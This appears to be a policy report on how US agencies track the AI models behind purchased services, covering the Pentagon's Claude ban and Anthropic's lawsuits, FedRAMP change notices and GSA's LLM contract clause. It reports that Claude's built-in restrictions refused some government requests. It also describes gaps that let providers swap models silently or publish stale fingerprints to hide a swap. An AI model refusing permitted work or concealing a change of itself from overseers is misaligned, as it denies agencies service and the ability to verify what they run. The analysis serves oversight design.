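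Michael said the change had improved the service. He told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. The comparison may be unfair to Claude, since the Pentagon had little reason to install newer versions of a model it was removing.

### What contractors had to remove

The department could decide what to run on its own networks, but it was much less clear what its contractors had to give up, because officials had described the ban in at least three ways.

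Hegseth's announcement on February 27 set the broadest ban, barring every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defense. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this. The chief information officer's order covered all contracts with defense suppliers and required offices to write the ban into current and future ones. In court, government lawyers said the designation only excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor from purchases involving national security systems.

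The trade associations described "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" over products that contained work Claude had helped to make. Palantir, for instance, could have asked whether workflows its programmers wrote with Claude's help were still banned once they ran on another company's model. The phrase "developed using" in the order to remove DeepSeek raises the same problem.

In Claude's case, uncertainty gave contractors a reason to remove more than the law required, whereas Section 889 gives them a reason not to look for banned equipment. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the ban, according to the Northern District of California, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the military. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers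 at the firm Blank Rome later advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping entirely is expensive, but it lets a contractor sign any statement about Claude without first working out what counts as use.

The department would also find it harder to confirm removal at its contractors than on its own systems. On a classified network, the cloud host can check which weights it has loaded. In a contractor's offices, the Pentagon largely relies on what the contractor reports, and a company that preferred Claude could keep using it to write code or draft reports. There is no public sign that any did. The Pentagon's phase-out did not test whether officials could find a hidden model, because they knew the model's name and its supplier from the start. If a vendor had concealed a model, officials would need time to discover it in addition to the months needed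 to replace it.

### Can a vendor change a model after delivering it?

The Pentagon originally feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the question routine, but that the Pentagon and Palantir saw a potential threat to their access. "What if this software went down, some guardrail picked up," Michael recalled thinking.

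In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of combat if it believed the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also objected to the terms themselves. The Pentagon argued that a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has a veto over military operations. Michael later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to ask for exceptions.

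Anthropic answered that it has no way to interfere. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The weights don't change on their own, and to update them Anthropic must deliver a complete new model, which the department tests before using. Claude Gov includes a feature that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the feature can't block anything. The bans on the two uses were contract terms that the company had no technical way to enforce. Anthropic defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

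The government did not rebut this technical account. It told the California court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). It now said the danger was that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version before delivering it. This resembles a silent model swap, except that the Pentagon would know it had received a new version and could test it before using it.

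Such tests work well for finding unwanted refusals because testers can request the exact tasks the military needs. They are a weaker defense against hidden sabotage, as with DeepSeek's models, but the government conceded that Claude posed no greater risk of sabotage than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with ChatGPT or Grok, it therefore has to trust OpenAI or xAI in the same way it had to trust Anthropic.

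### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Anthropic fought the ban in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the Northern District of California struck down the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The court held that the definition covers secret acts and does not fit a company that openly insists on its contract terms.

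The court also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence official specified in the department's rules. The court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic on March 4, the day after the determination, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

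The Pentagon made its second designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 Act behind the Acronis and DeepSeek orders. Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which refused in April to suspend it, so the designation stayed in force while the California case went on. After the August ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a designated risk, a day after the commerce secretary had said "We trust Anthropic" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

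On September 25, in case No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued integration of Claude into its systems, by the department or its contractors, was a risk the Act covers. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users asked for. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas. It rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term the department considered essential, and held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest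 the exclusion.

A restriction that a developer trains into a model's weights remains after delivery, so Anthropic can limit what a customer does with Claude even without access to the customer's systems. Both courts can therefore be right about the technology, but they disagree about how much a refusal proves. The California court discussed one episode from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem after learning of it, and the court saw no sign of malice or even negligence.

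Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases contractors' uncertainty. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the statute even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

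Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

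Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can stop using Claude through ordinary contracting decisions, as the California court made clear. Keeping Claude out of other companies' products would be harder. The government argued that its ordinary powers don't adequately deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The court replied that contractors may not sign subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that the government has barred from contracting. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf products, and a standard commercial model bought by a software vendor may well count as one.

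## FedRAMP: continuous monitoring of authorized cloud services

The Pentagon could test each new version of Claude before installing it, but an agency that uses AI as a cloud service usually can't, because the provider installs new versions on its own servers. The main federal check on such services is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which examines a service's security before agencies use it and monitors it afterwards.

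For years, a company needed an agency's approval before making a significant change to an authorized service. Under rules that become mandatory on January 1, 2027, most changes require only notice, and some changes of AI model may not require notice.

### What FedRAMP examines and who does the work

OMB set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share one thorough review of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. GAO's *Federal Authorization Program Usage Increasing, but Challenges Need to Be Fully Addressed* (2024) describes each party's role. The company that runs the service documents its security. An outside assessor tests the service and writes a report. A sponsoring agency reviews the report and, if it accepts the risk, issues an authority to operate, its formal permission to use the service. The program office at GSA then checks the assessment and lists the service on a public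 website, the FedRAMP Marketplace. Other agencies can rely on the same assessment, but each must issue its own authorization.

The provider hires and pays the assessor, as ProPublica pointed out in an investigation of the program.

In 2026 FedRAMP began calling its approval a "certification". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people had taken a "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk.

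The FedRAMP review is about security. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the provider to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The review therefore covers a model that reads an agency's files, but only as something that could leak, corrupt or lose data. The scope rule has no requirement about who trained the model or whether its answers are accurate, so certification is almost no evidence that a product meets a rule on origin or behavior. It is some evidence about suppliers, since the provider must document the outside services that handle federal data and justify using them.

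### The older cycle of scans, assessments and approvals

Under the older system, the provider scanned its service for known security flaws every month and sent the results to the agencies that used it. It tracked the flaws it had not yet fixed in a list called a plan of action and milestones. An assessor reexamined the service once a year. The scans would not have revealed a change of AI model, because they looked for known software flaws, and a different set of weights would not register as one.

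A change of model was more likely to come up when the provider requested permission for a significant change, meaning one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* page, now kept only as a legacy reference, sets out the steps. The provider analyzed the change and discussed it with the agency's authorizing official, the person who accepts the security risk. It then filed a request and engaged an assessor, who wrote a test plan. The provider could make the change only after the official had approved the request and the test plan. The assessor then tested the result, and the official could accept it, require a fix, or have the provider restore the previous version.

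This let an official outside the company ask about a new model before it went live. The official did not have to ask who had developed the model, but one who was concerned about the developer could refuse the change.

FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, a draft from April 2025, called this process a "devastating bottleneck" that kept new technology from agencies, raised their costs and made services less secure by delaying improvements. FedRAMP has since also abolished the list of unfixed flaws, because providers mostly used it to accept flaws for long periods.

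Monthly scanning is also ending. In June 2026, CISA directed agencies to fix flaws in order of risk, based on factors such as whether attackers can reach them from outside. FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scans "insufficient" for that purpose. New rules on finding and fixing flaws become mandatory on December 7, 2026. A provider that still isn't following them after March 7, 2027, will lose its certification.

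### Notice replaces approval

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June. The part on changes, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sorts them into three classes. (A change to the certification level of the whole service still requires a new assessment.)

| Class | What it covers | Notice to agencies | AI example in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular maintenance and ordinary updates | None | None |
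| Adaptive | Most changes that don't happen regularly | Within 10 business days after finishing | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
| Transformative | Rare, major changes that alter the service's risks | At least 30 and again 10 business days before starting; within 5 after finishing and 5 after testing | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as through a new outside service |

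In an emergency, the provider can make even a transformative change before sending the notices. This could cover switching to a backup model during an outage.

Each notice must name the class of change and explain why the provider chose it. It must also describe the change, the reason for it and its effect on customers, and include the provider's own impact analysis. It doesn't have to give a model's name, version or developer, so a provider might be able to describe a switch from an American model to a Chinese one simply as an improvement to the summarization feature.

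Notices must be available as both readable text and JSON, which software can process easily. An agency could write a program to collect notices from all its providers and pick out those that mention a model, but the program would miss a notice like the one above.

Providers must also file a quarterly report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, the report lists transformative changes, accepted vulnerabilities, incidents and the agencies that use the service directly. The summary mentions no similar list of adaptive changes, which include most additions of models.

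The rules apply to two kinds of certification. The older kind, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of a federal catalog of security controls. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) says the program will accept no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027, and existing certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. Rev5 providers have until June 1, 2027 to adopt the change notices, so some agencies may still be approving changes next spring. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), a February post, set a goal for a majority to switch by the end of 2026.

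FedRAMP 20x, the newer kind of certification, relies less on long written plans and more on evidence that the provider's systems generate automatically. Much of this evidence concerns Key Security Indicators, the security outcomes a provider must show it achieves. While drafting the 2026 rules, FedRAMP turned ten indicators, including one on change notices, into ordinary rules. It announced the first full 20x certification at the moderate security level only in November 2026, so there is little experience with the new system yet.

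Automated evidence could make changes to AI models much easier to detect. A provider that runs its own model could publish the digital fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, and the agency's software could flag a new fingerprint within minutes. The change rule doesn't require providers to publish fingerprints. A dishonest provider could also keep publishing the old fingerprint after swapping models, but the agency would find out about swaps that the provider wasn't trying to hide.

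### Four changes to the model behind a product

Suppose the hypothetical benefits assistant has a FedRAMP certification and the software vendor is the provider. The rule's two AI examples don't settle every case, so the classes given here are based on the most likely reading of its text.

| Event | Likely class | Who decides | When the agency hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the same model | Routine, or adaptive if the upgrade is large | Provider | Never, or up to 10 business days afterwards |
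| Different developer's model, inside an approved AI service | Adaptive | Provider | Up to 10 business days afterwards |
| Different developer's model, through a new outside service | Transformative | Provider | At least 30 business days before |
| Router added inside an approved AI service | Adaptive | Provider | Up to 10 business days after the router is in place, but not when it picks a model |
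| Router run by a new outside company | Transformative | Provider | At least 30 business days before, but not when it picks a model |
| Swap by a subprocessor outside the assessed boundary | None unless the provider learns of it | Subprocessor makes the swap; provider classifies it if it finds out | Probably never |

Routine changes under FedRAMP include "normal fixes and improvements as part of a regular development cycle". A vendor that releases a new version of its model every month could reasonably put each update in this class. Vendors are not supposed to send formal notices of routine changes, so a vendor that made these updates silently would be following FedRAMP's rules. A switch to a compressed copy of the model could also count as routine, since tuning a service's performance settings does. If the new version requires planning and a check that existing features still work, the adaptive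 class fits better.

When a vendor switches to a different developer's model, the class of the change depends mainly on where the agency's data goes. If the vendor uses a cloud platform that offers models from many developers, it can switch without sending data to a new company. The examples of adaptive changes include adding an AI model this way and replacing one component with a similar one. If the vendor instead connects to the new developer's own API, it is integrating a new outside service, which is an example of a transformative change.

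This distinction makes sense for protecting data. But replacing an American model with DeepSeek's weights on the same American platform would probably count as an adaptive change, so the agency could learn that its rule on origin had been broken two weeks after the breach began. The agency would get six weeks' notice of a switch between two American developers' APIs, even though that switch would break no rule on origin.

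Adding a router that selects among models on the same platform is probably an adaptive change. Sending requests through an outside gateway such as OpenRouter is probably transformative, because a new company then handles the agency's text. Either way, the agency is told about the router but not about which models it selects, because those selections look like the automated, day-to-day operations that FedRAMP's rule classes as routine. A notice listing every model and host the router could select would be far more useful to an agency with its own rule on origin or supplier. FedRAMP allows providers to add these details but doesn't require them.

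**A subprocessor's swap.** A subprocessor is a company that handles data for the provider, like the host in the invented case. Since the host reads benefit files, the vendor should have included it in the assessment. But the vendor draws the assessment boundary itself, so the host can still be left outside it if the vendor doesn't know about the host or wrongly decides that it never handles federal data.

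Companies with a FedRAMP certification must notify FedRAMP of changes. If the company hosting a vendor's AI model has no certification, it can replace the model without telling FedRAMP, and the vendor can't report the change unless it notices. If the host were moved inside the vendor's authorization boundary, the vendor would have to document how it uses the host and limits the risk to federal data, but it would still depend on the host to tell it about a new model.

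Since November 2026, FedRAMP's Marketplace has listed the outside services that each product uses and which of them are certified. An agency can now look up some of its nested vendors without asking anyone, which is real progress for rules about suppliers. The entries describe services, not models, so they provide much less information about a model's origin.

FedRAMP's change rule requires the provider to verify that the service is still secure and, for an adaptive change, that existing features work. It doesn't require anyone to test the model's behavior in any of these cases. The provider could meet the requirement on features by checking that the assistant still produces summaries, whether or not they are accurate. An agency with a rule on model behavior therefore has to run its own tests.

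Honest notices can still reveal a model swap sooner than testing. If an agency tests every quarter and the swap happens on a random date, the next test is about 45 days away on average, while notice of an adaptive change has to arrive within about 14 days.

### Watching the process instead of each change

The policy behind these rules is M-24-15, a July 2024 OMB memorandum. FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section VI. Continuous Monitoring* reproduces the relevant part. The memorandum encourages FedRAMP to monitor mainly the provider's change process "rather than individual changes", and to let providers deploy changes and fixes at their own pace. It also says agencies should generally use the same infrastructure as commercial customers. A provider that had to wait for federal approval would have a reason to run a separate government version, which might get security fixes late.

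RFC-0007 added that many agencies may use the same product, so one agency's objection could keep an improvement from all the others. The draft also argued that authorizing officials should consider their agency's overall risk instead of repeating complex engineering reviews.

The argument is persuasive for security patches, because a delayed patch leaves a flaw open and a company that tests its patches carefully will probably make good ones. It is weaker for a buyer's rule on a model's origin, because a provider with an excellent process can test a new model for weeks and still install one from a banned developer if the process doesn't include checking who made it.

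That can be fixed without going back to prior approval. An agency could require the provider to add a step in which an employee records the new model's developer and base model and compares them with the agency's rules. The agency would then be monitoring a process that covers what it cares about. FedRAMP doesn't require such a step, but a contract can, and RFC-0007 said the standard would not override stricter agreements with agencies. (GSA's AI clause contains a change notice of its own.)

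A more serious objection is that providers classify their own changes. FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, draft guidance from May 2025, made the provider "solely responsible" for this decision and said it did not have to consult an assessor about a change it considered adaptive. The provider has an obvious reason to choose a lower class, because a transformative change requires at least six weeks' advance notice, while an adaptive one can go ahead immediately and a routine one needs no notice.

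The 2025 draft had several protections that are missing from the current change rule. A provider unsure how to classify a change had to choose the most serious class that was likely to apply. It could not make a transformative change until an assessor agreed. The current rule only recommends a review, and only where human judgment is necessary. Under the draft, assessors also had to tell FedRAMP about providers that broke the standard. The draft recommended opting agencies out of transformative changes automatically where possible, which would have let an agency keep its approved model until it had checked the new one.

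The provider must still keep records of how it classified each change, give them to FedRAMP on request, and keep a year of past notices available. FedRAMP can require a provider with a poor track record to seek approval in advance. Under FedRAMP's draft guidance, assessors must also check compliance with every applicable rule.

These checks probably work better for adaptive changes than for routine ones. If a notice is vague, the agency can ask which model the provider added. But if the provider calls a change routine, it sends no notice, so the agency has no reason to ask, and FedRAMP would have to request the provider's records without knowing what to look for.

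### The fast track for AI services

In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing AI chatbots meant for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria. The service had to offer business features such as single sign-on and control over what each user can access. It had to keep customers' data separate, and anything a model learned from training on that data could not leave the customer's environment without permission. It needed demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to be available through GSA's schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

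ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list, and OpenAI planned to complete a 20x authorization at the low security level by early November. That would be very fast for FedRAMP, which acknowledged that final authorizations had been taking more than a year and sometimes almost two (FedRAMP, 2025).

The fast track moves AI services up the queue for a security review but doesn't add a review of the AI itself. None of the five criteria concerns who developed the model, how accurate it is or whether the provider will announce a new one. Eleven months before the DeepSeek order, an American company with a chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights could in principle have met all five.

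### What it costs

GAO asked agencies and providers what they had spent on authorizations from 2020 through 2022. Most had not fully tracked this spending, so their figures are estimates. Eight providers reported between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, with an average of about $1.55 million. The providers counted different expenses. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and system upgrades. Sponsoring agencies' estimates ranged from $12,000 to $706,000 per service, with nearly all between $69,000 and $400,000.

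The government doesn't seem to have a reliable figure for what a year of monitoring costs. Homeland Security included annual assessments in its estimates but didn't list them separately. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* described a January 2026 FedRAMP proposal to make providers report what they spend on outside assessments. FedRAMP dropped the idea in February after reading the public comments.

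Recording which model each service runs would add little to these costs. FedRAMP contacted 662 certified services in July 2026. If each changed its model every month, and an employee spent an hour recording each change at the $94.76 hourly rate from the Section 889 estimate, the total would be about $750,000 a year. That is half of what the average provider spent to get authorized, and it is probably too high, since many of these services may not use AI. Finding out which model a service runs could cost much more where the provider depends on a host that won't tell it.

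FedRAMP has had few people to review what providers send. MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled* reported that the program office had about 18 full-time employees after deep cuts to its contractors. FedRAMP had authorized 374 services by then, about 21 per employee. In April 2026 it was preparing to hire cybersecurity staff for two-year terms, according to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026).

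### Do agencies read the reports?

A notice helps only if someone at the agency reads it. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that continuous monitoring met all of GAO's criteria for only three of the eight systems. The Transportation Department met the criteria for both of its systems. The State Department and the Small Business Administration each could not show that they had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for one of their systems. State said the responsible teams had moved in a reorganization. The Department of Veterans Affairs had reviewed the reports but could not show that it collected or reviewed audit logs, the records of activity on a system.

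Six of the eight systems therefore had someone reading the provider's reports. The sample is too small to represent the government, and GAO didn't check whether any report mentioned a change of AI model. The shortcomings in monitoring are long-standing. A March 2026 review by the inspectors general's council drew on 35 reports from 2014 to 2024, and its recommendations included effective continuous monitoring and oversight of providers. GAO also found that nine agencies were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization in late 2022. The provider of such a service has no duty to send FedRAMP notices if it has no certification at all.

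The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2019) found that the FedRAMP program office lacked an adequate structure of goals and objectives. As a result, the office could not properly measure its effectiveness, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP office lacks mission clarity, watchdog says*.

FedRAMP has done better at the simpler task of getting providers to answer email. In late 2025 providers missed urgent messages about a CISA emergency directive because they had neglected their inboxes, so FedRAMP began testing the inboxes every quarter. In March 2026 it wrote to 635 services, and 80% responded. By July a provider could lose its certification for ignoring the test, and 652 of 662 services responded. FedRAMP followed up with the others four times and asked their customers for help. It then published the names of the ten that had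 not replied, including services from Accenture Federal Services and CGI Federal. They had until August 4 to submit a plan or lose their certification.

These tests show only that a provider can be reached, but FedRAMP has also used them to ask other questions. In March it asked whether providers met a new requirement for guides to secure settings, and 91% of those that replied said they did. It could use the same form to ask about the AI models behind each service. Some providers might not know the answer, but FedRAMP could get at least a partial count quickly, since the July test gave providers only one week to reply.

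### What monitoring missed at Microsoft

Journalists uncovered the best-documented failures, which involve Microsoft. In late 2024 FedRAMP's reviewers examined GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. According to ProPublica, an internal report found that a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" left them unable to judge its overall security with confidence. FedRAMP approved the product anyway, with what ProPublica called "a kind of 'buyer beware' notice" to agencies (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security*). The reviewers knew that information was missing, but detecting a problem does little good if the government approves the product regardless.

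ProPublica also found that for years Microsoft had used engineers in China, among others, to maintain cloud systems for parts of the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce. The systems were in Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, which FedRAMP had approved for data at the moderate security level. In a similar arrangement at the Pentagon, Americans with security clearances supervised foreign engineers but often lacked the skills to understand the engineers' work. The Pentagon arrangement had lasted almost a decade, according to *Zero Trust*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the reporting.

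Microsoft knew where its engineers worked, but it is unclear what it told FedRAMP. Microsoft may have failed to disclose their location, or FedRAMP may have failed to ask. The new change notices might not have helped in either case. If the engineers were already doing this work when FedRAMP approved the service, Microsoft had no change to report. The vendor of an AI product that contained a noncompliant model from the start would also have no change to report.

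## The GSA contract clause on large language models

FedRAMP lets a provider announce a new AI model without naming it, so an agency that wants more detail has to require it in the contract. Since October 19, 2026, GSA's contracting officers have had to include a standard clause, 552.239-7001, in new contracts for products built on large language models. The clause covers the model's behavior, foreign control of the model and the handling of government data. Its strongest requirement to report a model change applies only when the change makes the product worse, so a vendor could switch to a better model from a banned country without triggering that requirement.

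### The policy on "unbiased" AI

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". OMB's December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 told agencies how to do this and set two rules for the models' behavior: truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

The first draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), turned the principles into contract terms. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI systems were truthful and did not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It made OMB's preference for American AI a strict requirement. It also barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of company policies, which was the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

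The final text omits most of the language about neutrality. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. But according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the contractor must still hand over, on request, its methods of testing for the unbiased principles, and the government may check the model for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflect how "unworkable" the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

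A tester would have the same problem. An agency can check a factual answer against a reference, but without a definition of ideological content, two officials could grade the same answer differently. A contractor would also struggle to tell whether its new model was more biased than the old one, and so whether it had anything to report.

### Three texts in seven months

GSA released the first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, and planned to add it to its schedule contracts. Companies quickly criticized its broad scope and its ban on foreign AI, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

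The second draft covered only large language models. GSA published it on June 17 with a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The agency accepted comments until August 3 and received more than 75.

On September 28 GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which let it use the clause before completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could add it to existing contracts. GSA set November 6 as the date to add it to the schedule contracts, according to an October alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

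| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of models | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All language models "used or made available" and the companies behind them, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract sets a date | Will mentions no change |
| Origin | Only American AI systems, with no foreign-made or foreign-controlled AI components | Limits on foreign control and security risks; incidental foreign components allowed | Foreign-control requirements remain, with an exception for fully open models |
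| Notice before a planned change | 30 days, for material changes to the disclosed systems or to service providers | 30 days, for adding, replacing or materially changing a model or a company in the chain | Will mentions no change |
| Notice after a harmful change | 7 days from identifying it | 7 days from identifying it | 7 days from identifying it |
| Notice of violations | Security incidents only | 72 hours, for any known violation | 72 hours, for a material violation |
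| Flow-down | Contractor answers for its service providers | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data |
| Proof of compliance | Existing documents, on request | Flow-down or an attestation from each company | Flow-down, attestations and records of vetting |

GSA's rule on origin changed the most. In April the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, objected that even American companies use foreign training data, developers and open-source components. Read literally, the March draft could have made an American model noncompliant because of one foreign software library. A rule that strict would have given contractors good reason not to examine their products closely.

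The June draft focused instead on who owned, controlled and hosted the model. GSA also asked the public whether the draft dealt with foreign owners who could change a model and "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions without changing the contracting entity". This describes a silent model swap. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement answered this question in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), but discussed only foreign contributions to open-source models.

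The June draft's 30-day notice would be the best protection against a model swap because it covers any replacement, whether the new model is better or worse. The coalition wanted GSA to limit the notice to changes the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. Will's account of the final revisions mentions neither this limit nor removal of the notice. But *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, by the technology blogger Zava (2026), describes the final terms on model changes without mentioning the notice. An agency that wants advance warning should make sure its own contract requires it.

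### What the contractor has to report

The seven-day notice covers any "material change that materially increases" biased output, weakens the model's safeguards, or makes its answers less accurate or otherwise worse. The contractor must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any harm it found. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may have been using the worse model for months before it is notified.

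The contractor may also fail to notice that the product has become worse. Suppose a new model increases the share of benefit summaries with a serious error by half, from 2% to 3%. A contractor that checks 200 summaries before the change and 200 after would find, on average, four with serious errors before and six after. That difference could easily be chance, so even an honest contractor might never identify a problem, and the seven-day period would never start.

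Another term can give an agency advance notice that a model will be replaced, even if the new model is better. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the successor alongside the current model, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. But the term refers to versions, which fits an upgrade from the same developer more naturally than a switch to a different one, and a contractor can make reasonable efforts and still fail to provide this access.

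If a third party controls a model's retirement, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice. It must also make its best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A contractor that passed on the notice on October 7 would have left the agency 54 days to test a replacement. The requirement works well for large developers that announce retirements publicly, but it doesn't help when a host changes the model without telling anyone.

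The most useful term for detecting swaps may be the requirement that the contractor provide, through an API, a summary of the system's intermediate steps, including which model the system chose for a request. If the benefits assistant's vendor saves the model and host names that appear in the gateway's replies, the agency could write a program that flags a new name the same day.

This duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. A vendor that throws away the gateway's labels has less to show the agency, so the agency should require it to keep them. If the system can't produce the summary when the agency awards the contract, the vendor may supply something else while it uses best efforts to develop one. The stricter March draft also required the system to give a reason for each routing decision. Neither version would reveal when a host puts the old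 label on a new model.

An agency that suspects a model swap should also ask for the records before the contract ends, because when it ends the contractor must permanently delete government data, including backups, unless the agency tells it otherwise in writing. The deleted data could include logs that contain employees' prompts and show which model answered them.

### Which companies the clause reaches

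The June draft assigned duties by role, so they could reach a developer who had no contract with the government and never saw its data. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the requirements had to flow through the entire supply chain. Nvidia objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. The final clause flows down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, but it defines a subcontractor as a company at any tier that handles government data.

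This makes sense for protecting data. But the company that trained a derived model, and so knows its base model, may have published the weights without ever handling government data. The clause does not require that company to disclose the base model. The host that downloads the weights does have duties under the clause, but it may know only what the developer published.

The clause treats open models differently depending on how much their developers publish. The prime contractor doesn't have to pass the requirements on origin, ownership or foreign control down to subcontractors for open-source components or for fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, whose training code and data remain private. DeepSeek's models would not qualify, because the company keeps its training data private.

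The distinction is reasonable, since outsiders can study a fully open model's training data and may be able to retrace how its developer built it. With an open-weight model, they can examine only the trained model. But a host could claim to run a fully open model while running an open-weight one, and the agency would need the host's records to find out. The prime contractor also remains responsible for implementing the clause, so the exception may leave it with a duty that its subcontractor doesn't share.

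The prime contractor must make its best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and it shows compliance through flow-down terms, attestations and records of its vetting. The June draft defined an attestation as a statement by someone with authority at the supplier that the supplier had met the requirements. The contractor therefore has to ask its suppliers, which the reasonable inquiry under Section 889 does not require, and a host that lied would be making a false written statement. But an attestation is poor evidence about a model installed months later, so a careful agency would require a new one after every change.

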